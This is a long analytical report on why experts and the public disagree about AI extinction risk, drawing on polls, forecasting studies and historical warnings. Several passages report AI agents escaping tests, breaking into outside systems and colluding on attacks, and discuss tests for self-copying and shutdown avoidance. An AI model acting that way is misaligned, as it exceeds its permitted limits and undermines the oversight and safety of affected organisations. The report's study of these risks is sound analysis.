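Longer discussion might work better than a headline or a script. After the participants in its 2022 tournament failed to agree, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

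Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They debated online and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. By the end, both sides could describe their opponents' arguments well. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100 barely moved:

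| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small fall in the worried group's estimates was only partly due to the discussion. Three of the six who lowered theirs said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning but said they would respond to real demonstrations, such as AI seeking power in harmful ways or helping create lethal technologies. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

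Both sides would change their views depending on whether METR or a similar group found by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would be more worried if this happened, and the worried group would be less worried if it did not. Yet the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

Part of the reason is that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. If they thought they had a 20% chance of later raising their estimate to 1%, their present estimate would already have to be at least 0.2% (0.2 × 1%). They may still become much more worried, but to be consistent they must consider that unlikely.

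Neither economic growth nor most measures of AI's abilities would have changed the participants' minds much. Both groups already thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the median estimates were 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics). They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group thought AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

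The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while those who were worried reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that the two sides differ mainly in their predictions and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their moral values. This makes it hard for outsiders to decide whom to believe, because they can easily tell whether they share a speaker's values but not whether the speaker understands how AI will develop.

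Even after weeks of study, both groups of forecasters said they would learn a good deal from seeing people on their own side change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests important new evidence. Ordinary voters also rely on people they trust. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election studies from the 1940s onwards in which conversations with respected members of a community influenced people more than the mass media did.

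### Trust in AI companies and scientists

The heads of AI companies start at a disadvantage because many people don't trust them. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none at all. Another 21% had some trust, and only 3% had a lot. Trippenbach and colleagues report a milder result from surveys in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, where 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought that they did.

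People who distrust AI executives may still fear AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans distrusted the executives and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% did both (74 + 73 − 100). A person who distrusts a company may ignore its warnings, but may also expect it to build something dangerous.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 Americans (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue in October 2025, but that supporters of the two parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If that division continues, people could come to judge scientists' warnings along party lines, even if they had no strong opinion about AI before.

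### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics argue that companies warn of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. The warnings may also draw attention away from present harms that people could sue the companies over. If self-interest were the main explanation, most warnings should come from people who profit from AI, and giving them should help those people raise money or sell products and require little sacrifice from them.

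Some facts fit the suspicion that AI leaders' warnings serve their own interests. Altman and Amodei have warned of catastrophe while their companies continued to build more capable systems. A technology that its makers consider powerful enough to end the world may well attract investors. Strict safety rules could also benefit large companies if smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. Under Amodei's proposed limits, Anthropic would have given up nothing unless its rivals agreed.

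Other facts count against the view that people warn about AI to benefit AI companies. Turing, Wiener and Good gave their warnings decades before the leading companies existed. Yoshua Bengio gave his as a university professor. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Employees of the leading companies were probably underrepresented among the AI researchers who gave a median 10% chance of extinction or something similar in December 2024.

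Business Today, summarising an analysis by MIT Technology Review, accepts that companies gain from presenting AI as world-changing but points out that calling your own product a possible catastrophe is not an obvious way to sell it. Such warnings also invite regulation, which most Americans already want. Marketing may explain the timing and tone of some executives' statements, but it cannot explain the warnings as a whole.

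People outside the companies can have motives too. Soares has a book to promote, and his institute depends on donations. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have a strong personal reason to believe in the danger, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Those who play down the danger may also have a stake. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, and Yann LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the idea of a grave threat.

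These motives affect how strongly a claim counts as evidence, not whether it is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. If an executive would be equally likely to give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger and the listener should stay at 10%. If the executive would be twice as likely to give it if the danger was real than if it was not, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

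The estimate should not fall below 10% in either case. Someone who decides that a warning is pure marketing has a reason to ignore it, but not to think that AI is safe. They still have to consider the arguments and the behaviour of real systems, which don't depend on who owns shares.

### Does using AI make its power easier to believe in?

People without technical training might judge claims about AI from their own experience of using it, instead of having to decide whom to trust. The Future of Life Institute found in the autumn of 2025 that 46% of Americans used AI tools at least once a week, while 44% had used them very little or not at all. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether using AI makes people more inclined to believe claims about its power.

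Using a chatbot may make forecasts of rapid progress seem more plausible to a person who watches it write a working program in a minute, or ridiculous to one who catches it inventing a book title. Much also depends on which system people use, since someone who tried a free chatbot in 2023 and gave up has seen little of what AI can do now.

The surveys closest to this question measured worry about AI, not belief in its abilities. In 2023, frequent AI users were more afraid of extinction than non-users, but in 2026 frequent users were less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country. Travis M. found no relationship between how much people said they knew about AI and how much they worried about it, although his sample included only ten people who called themselves experts.

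Even the difference in 2023 does not show that using AI changed anyone's mind, because people who already thought AI was powerful had more reason to try it. A better test would take a group of non-users, give a randomly chosen half access to a leading system for a few months, then ask everyone to forecast what AI will be able to do and, separately, how dangerous it will be.

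## Did the warnings and incidents of 2023 to 2026 change public opinion?

Americans became much more uneasy about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Since then the warnings have grown more alarming and AI agents have attacked real organisations, but national opinion has changed only a little. The main exception is liberals, who have become more worried while conservatives have not. Politicians began to respond seriously in 2026.

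### The main events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a pause |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 22 October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement on superintelligence |
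| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that AI agents broke out of tests |
| September 2026 | Former Anthropic researchers warn of extinction, and Dario Amodei calls for slower development |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six technology executives sign a safety accord |
| 18 November 2026 | CAIS organises a statement against Anthropic |

The March 2023 letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. The May 2023 statement asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Amodei and Sam Altman, according to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. The October 2025 statement went further than either, calling for a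 ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. Meta reported a similar case in August. Veiga notes that people had disabled some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can go well beyond their assigned task, but weaker evidence of how often they would with every safeguard in place.

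In September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at 10%, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, replied that his own estimate was above 10%. Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, then wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) quotes Benton as saying that many safety researchers felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take their company's place if it stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if it carried on.

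Amodei's call for slower development followed on 12 September. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’: Anthropic CEO urges AI slowdown* (2026) gives two of his reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack targets unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps:

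1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees.
2. The American government would let the companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law.
3. The United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

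### The rise of 2023

The largest change in American opinion came early. In Pew Research Center's yearly question, general concern about AI was almost the same in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, as in 2021. By the following summer it had risen by 14 points. During those eight months, tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the first three warnings in the table appeared. Because Pew asks the question only once a year, its results don't show how much each of these contributed to the increase.

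Many Americans already feared that AI could end humanity when CAIS published the best-known warning of 2023, and there is no sign that the warning increased this fear. On 3 April, twelve days after the pause letter and before Hinton left Google, YouGov found that nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. On 17 May, still before the CAIS statement, Reuters reported that most Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. By November, the share concerned in YouGov's polling was slightly lower than in April. The pause letter may have had more effect than the CAIS statement, but YouGov's series begins too late to show it.

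Some of the growth in concern has come from people who previously had no opinion. Research!America asked people to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about risks such as job loss, lost privacy and misuse of data. Neither statement mentioned extinction. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell by about nine points and the share who were unsure fell by about seven.

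### Stable nationally, but not among liberals

A Reuters/Ipsos question provides the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the later events. In August 2025, 58% of American adults said that AI could put the future of humankind at risk, while 20% disagreed, according to Government Technology. In autumn 2026, after the superintelligence statement, the July incidents and the September warnings, 62% of voters said so. Part of this small rise may be due to polling voters instead of all adults. The 2025 sample was large and random, with a margin of error of 1.5 points according to Ipsos, so sampling error that year is unlikely to have hidden a big change.

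In YouGov's polling, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If three in ten adults are liberals and nobody else changed their mind, a 19-point rise among liberals would raise the national figure by less than six points (0.3 × 19), which is not far from what Reuters and Ipsos found. The questions also measure different things. A liberal who already thought in 2023 that AI could endanger humanity may since have begun to worry about it without changing their answer to the Reuters/Ipsos question.

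It is harder to say when liberals changed, because YouGov's comparison gives only the start and end of the period. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers found no party divide over AI in October 2025, just before the superintelligence statement. By June 2026, a month before the first disclosures, Pew found that Democrats were seven points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI. Those surveys were about AI in general, but conservatives were still the group more worried about losing control of AI that spring. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* describes a poll of 1,004 registered voters, completed on 2 March 2026, in which 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The figure was 58% among Republicans and 63% among very conservative voters.

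Liberals' general unease about AI therefore rose before the incidents, but their fear of extinction may have risen later, perhaps partly because of the incidents. Nobody can be sure, because Fox News and YouGov asked different questions, and fear of being controlled by AI differs from fear of being killed by it.

### Before and after September 2026

Americans' views of AI were slightly more negative in a monthly poll taken around the time of the September warnings. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. It found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March. But a sample of 1,277 has a margin of error of at least 2.7 points. If the August sample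 was about the same size, the margin for the difference between the two months is nearly four points, so the rise could easily be chance.

The warnings had reached most people: in the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development. If the three-point rise was real, came entirely from those people, and nobody moved the other way, only about 4% of them changed their answer (3 ÷ 0.69). That fits the experiments in which a single warning made people slightly more worried.

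This comparison doesn't show whether the July incidents changed opinion, because the August poll came after them. Pew's 2026 survey and the second Annenberg Public Policy Center survey both ended before OpenAI's disclosure in late July, so they provide a good baseline but no later result for comparison. The incidents may have had little effect because few people knew of them. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups, for example, had not heard of the attack by OpenAI's agents.

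Unlike pollsters who found opinion stable, YouGov concluded that Americans' concerns were "rising quickly", based on a poll taken on almost the same September weekend as the one by Reuters and Ipsos. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain that month.

Years of increasingly serious warnings may have affected public opinion even though the national figures ended almost where they started. In YouGov's series, concern about extinction fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, perhaps because people had used AI for two years without a disaster. By June 2025 it had risen most of the way back. Familiarity may reduce fear while warnings renew it, so that the two effects roughly cancel out, but this is only a guess.

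### Other explanations for the worry

Growing use of AI is unlikely to be the main cause of fear. Frequent users were the more worried group in YouGov's 2023 poll on extinction, but fear did not grow between 2023 and 2025, even as hundreds of millions more people started using AI.

Fear for jobs fits the timing better. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by six points in a year, and from 62% to 75% among adults under 30. Over roughly the same period, Pew found that general concern about AI in that age group rose by eight points. Democrats were also more worried than Republicans about jobs, as they were on YouGov's extinction question. According to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried in June 2026 that AI would threaten a job in their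 own household. CBS News found in September that opinions on AI were more closely related to job fears than to age or party.

But the influence could also run the other way. Someone who already dislikes AI for another reason may be more likely to believe that it will destroy jobs, and people who worry about one danger of AI tend to worry about the others.

Data centres have caused a separate argument. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll from early 2026 in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. In September, an Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams found that about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres, whatever their party. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that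 this opposition is distinct from the fear of extinction, though both are directed at AI. The two Annenberg surveys support this distinction, since only opposition to data centres grew between them.

Data centres could still explain some of the change among Democrats. The share who were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026. People already angry about how much water and electricity data centres use may be more willing to believe other bad news about AI.

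Party loyalty probably matters too. Trump has backed rapid development and dismissed the warnings, which gives his supporters a reason to discount them and his opponents a reason to take them seriously. But American party politics cannot explain everything. In Australia, the share of people who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Americans who fear AI also come from both the left and the right. On 15 September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, were the main speakers at an event against uncontrolled AI.

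### Belief, attention and votes

People can follow a warning closely without changing their beliefs, and even those who believe it may not change how they vote. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that in June 2026 most voters who thought extinction was likely still left AI out of their top two issues. A reader of the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* compared this kind of result with climate change. In one survey, more than half of young people said that humanity was doomed, yet support for Europe's green parties did not surge.

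AI became more prominent in American politics before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes possible 2028 presidential candidates rushing to publish AI plans. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced one on 22 September. Days before the vote, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would have little or no control over it.

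The Democrats' win in the midterms is weak evidence that fear of AI changed many votes, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters had many other reasons to be dissatisfied. Politicians may have paid more attention to AI because the incidents and warnings had worried them, or because they expected voters to care about it later.

### Sanders's bill and the White House accord

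Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, before Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay. The September warnings cannot have prompted the bill, though they may have won it more support. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office cited the summer's incidents. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that Sanders also cited a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at AI companies that progress might outrun people's ability to control the systems.

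The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could force a company to dissolve.

Sanders's bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to the summary that MeriTalk quotes, the ban would cover a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that AGI. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI. The bill could therefore ban systems that are already on sale, and a voter who opposes superintelligence in a poll might not support the bill. It had little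 chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress of the time, and Trump could veto it if a later Congress passed it.

The White House accord was much milder. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and report to an independent committee of their board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up these terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

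The July incidents seem to have influenced the accord's text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, after three of the six had disclosed such cases. Public opinion had less obvious influence, since the accord doesn't slow development or give federal officials a major role in setting safety standards. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, most people wanted officials to have that role, and 55% thought slower development would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be a bad thing.

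On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the new usage spreads, people polled about superintelligence may think the questions are about chatbots.

### Critics of the warnings

Some Americans shared Trump's doubts about the September warnings, but more thought they were sincere. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Some of the companies' decisions that month were costly enough to count against the marketing explanation. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reports that OpenAI stopped developing an unreleased model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity dangers. Altman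 also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to *Politico* (2026), an article about the Politico poll in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

Other critics accept that there are serious problems but disagree about their cause. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told reporters that many of the risks people blame on AI are really problems of government, concentrated power and the distribution of wealth. She wants the law to require companies to build safe systems that people can control, and governments to tax those who profit. Neither her argument nor her remedies depend on whether AI will ever surpass people.

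Critics also complain that Anthropic does not act on its own warnings. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a statement CAIS organised on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. CAIS also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promises to pause development even if competitors did not do so. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

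The signatories included safety researchers, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Steven Pinker, who had argued for years that fears of an AI takeover were misplaced, also signed. A safety researcher could sign because they thought Anthropic was building something dangerous, while an accelerationist could sign because they thought it was frightening people about something useful. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of distrust in Anthropic, but only weak evidence of how many signatories expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

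## How can an outsider tell a sound early warning from a false alarm?

To judge a warning, an outsider can check the past predictions of the person giving it, find out whether the experts who agree reached their views separately, and look for a disputed step that someone can test. These checks are more useful than considering how eminent, sincere or neglected the person is, which usually doesn't separate a sound warning from a false alarm. Even after these checks, the outsider will often be unsure and will have to decide how much precaution to take.

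### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice knows too little to judge the subject directly, but may have five kinds of evidence about the experts:

1. the arguments each gives, and how each answers the other
2. whether other experts agree
3. credentials, and the opinions of people who assess experts
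4. interests and biases
5. track records.

Novices can't check most of an expert's technical statements, but they can notice whether experts answer each other's points. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. One complaint in the AI dispute is that Steven Pinker never answered the argument about off switches. If the complaint is fair, it counts somewhat against him. The worried side's arguments also have gaps, such as the unproven step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

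Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they copied one another. Goldman shows this with probabilities. A first expert's warning is evidence to the extent that the expert would be more likely to give it if the danger were real. A second expert's warning adds evidence only if, given the first warning, the second expert would still be more likely to agree if the danger were real. In the earlier example, a warning that doubled the odds of danger raised a listener's estimate from 10% to about 18%. A second expert who studied the evidence separately might double the odds again, raising the estimate to about 31%. Disciples who repeat whatever the first expert says leave the estimate at about 18%, no matter how many of them there are.

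Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One good reason to be cautious about the principle is that people choose whom to follow, and if they choose carefully, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

Goldman's point applies to open letters about AI. Many signatories have read the same few books and worked at the same few institutes, so 1,000 signatures represent far fewer than 1,000 independent judgements. The same is true of sceptics who repeat Andrew Ng's comparison of fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Agreement is more convincing when people started from different evidence. For example, Wiener worried about machines with badly chosen goals after studying a checkers program in 1960, and investigators in 2026 worried about the same problem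 after reading the records of AI agents that had broken out of a test.

Credentials do little to settle this dispute, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award and disagree about the danger. The award also recognises their work on neural networks rather than any skill at predicting catastrophes.

Experts' interests are often the easiest evidence for a novice to find. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. AI executives and chip sellers have obvious interests, but Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is a greater problem, because it makes agreement among its members less informative. AI researchers as a group benefit when people think AI is promising and safe enough to fund, while AI safety researchers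 benefit when people think it is dangerous. A novice could reasonably discount both groups' claims a little and give more weight to people who lost money or status by speaking out.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice in 2001 could not have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have knowledge that others lack, especially if each question had so many possible answers that luck is unlikely.

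Anyone can check a capability forecast, like a predicted eclipse, when the date arrives, by looking up the benchmark score. Outsiders can therefore already tell that people who expected rapid progress have mostly done better. But no one has a track record on human extinction, and success at forecasting test scores has so far revealed little about who is right on that. Goldman's criteria are therefore much more useful for judging claims about how fast AI will progress than claims about how dangerous it will be.

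### Two warnings that proved right

Ernest Rutherford had good reason to call atomic power "moonshine" in a 1933 speech, since physicists then used far more energy to split atoms than they got back. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of a way around the problem. If an atom split by one neutron released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. After 80 doublings, about as many atoms would have split as there are in a kilogram of uranium.

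Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would work, and his early guesses were wrong. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard then urged other physicists not to publish results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and explained that he meant about 10%. Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". By March 1939, experiments had shown that uranium released the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs.

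For more than five years, an outsider had no good way to choose between the world's most famous nuclear physicist and a little-known refugee. Physicists could settle the question by testing in a laboratory whether any element released enough neutrons.

The second case is Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. In a talk for Big Think, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, says that the analyst Harry Markopolos went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with calculations showing the fraud. Clarke thinks the warnings failed because the officials were lawyers who could not follow the mathematics. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) disputes this, arguing that they did not need to follow it. Many financial experts distrusted Madoff and could have suggested simple ways to catch him in a lie, such as asking a third party whether his trades had taken place.

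Both disputes depended on something people could check. The closest equivalent for AI is to test whether systems resist being shut down or copy themselves without permission. An outsider would learn more from a positive result than from another eminent person's opinion, though the result would not prove that a catastrophe is coming.

### Two alarms that did not come true

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed many people, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. Farmers grew far more food, largely because of new varieties of wheat and rice that plant breeders had developed before the book came out. Ehrlich had excellent credentials, but in the study of butterflies, not farming. He correctly saw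 that the population was growing fast but wrongly assumed that food production could not keep up.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler called this the "gray goo" problem, and it was one of the dangers Bill Joy popularised in 2000. Nobody has built such a machine. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that one was likely in the foreseeable future. Drexler himself argued that year that nanotechnology factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves.

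Drexler's arithmetic was as sound as Szilard's and had the same form, but uranium atoms really do release extra neutrons, while the self-copying machine never got beyond a design. An outsider judging an argument about explosive growth should therefore ask whether the thing that is supposed to multiply exists, or whether anyone is close to making it. By this test, AI warnings have become stronger since 2015, because capable AI systems now exist, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to improve them, and AI already does a growing share of AI research. It is still unknown whether this will lead to explosive growth.

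### Why the people who were right are a poor guide

Clarke and R. P. Eddy, another former White House official, tried to turn such cases into general advice in their book *Warnings* (2017). They studied experts who had predicted disasters such as the flooding of New Orleans and the nuclear accident at Fukushima but had been ignored by the authorities. They call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose prophecies nobody believed.

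They drew 24 factors from these cases, under four headings: the warning, the person who gives it, the decision-makers and the critics. In Big Think, Clarke describes a typical Cassandra as an internationally recognised expert who works from data, has never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Many have an off-putting manner and get more insistent when people ignore them. Decision-makers tend to resist if the disaster has never happened before, if they don't understand the evidence, or if nobody in particular is responsible for acting. Critics may reject the idea without saying what is wrong with the data. Clarke says people laugh when he asks about an asteroid destroying a city, partly because they have seen Bruce Willis blow up an asteroid in a film.

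He also suggests checking whether people who give warnings share their data with other experts and ask to be proved wrong. He finds that people with sound warnings do this, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. This is good advice because it rewards people for exposing their claims to criticism.

The book's chapter on AI presents Eliezer Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. Clarke and Eddy report that he thought superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody would know until it was too late. He fits their description only in part, because he felt responsible but in 2017 had to argue from theory, since there was no superintelligence to collect data on. Hinton and Bengio fit better because both were leading experts with no history of predicting disasters. Bengio had even once complained of fear-mongering.

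But fitting the description proves little, because Clarke and Eddy based it on people who turned out to be right. This is called survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 experts each warn of a different disaster and 50 of them are right. Suppose too that 90% of those 50 are data-driven, insistent and ignored, but so are 60% of the 950 who are wrong. Then 45 of the experts who fit the description are right and 570 are wrong, so fitting it raises the chance that a warning is right from 5% to only about 7% (45 ÷ 615). Studying only people who were right can't show how useful the description is, because that also depends on how many of the people who were wrong fit it.

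*Warnings* praises an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The anonymous investor who writes Bayesian Investor objects that thousands of equally competent people issue warnings about companies. The investor ignores most of these warnings because the good ones look so much like the bad ones. When the investor scored the Madoff case on the book's own factors, it came out as fairly low priority. The investor also found a factual error in the AI chapter, which states that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half did.

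Garber (2017), in a review of Clarke and Eddy's book *Warnings*, points out that they rely on an analyst's subjective judgement of the factors and give no way to rank one threat against another. Clarke's own judgement is not always cautious. At the MIT event he disputed the consensus figure of 3 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, saying that seas could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even 6 metres by 2075 would need an average rise of about 10 centimetres a year, roughly twenty times the recent rate.

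Survivorship bias also affects the examples used against skeptics. People still quote Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" because he was wrong, but they don't quote the many physicists who correctly told inventors that their perpetual-motion machines would not work.

### How often are alarms false?

The remedy for survivorship bias is to collect the warnings that proved wrong too. Hansen and Tickner tried to do this for health and environmental rules in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation, then checked each one against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67%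 or more) that the risk was not there.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

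Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that critics of regulation often cite bad examples. The count does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but it is not among the four because no regulator acted on it. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the 88.

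The choice of cases is another weakness. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that most came from a few publications, several of which were books attacking health scares. Their authors presumably picked what they thought were the clearest false alarms, yet nearly a third were real risks. But the cases are not a random sample of warnings, and forgotten alarms are missing.

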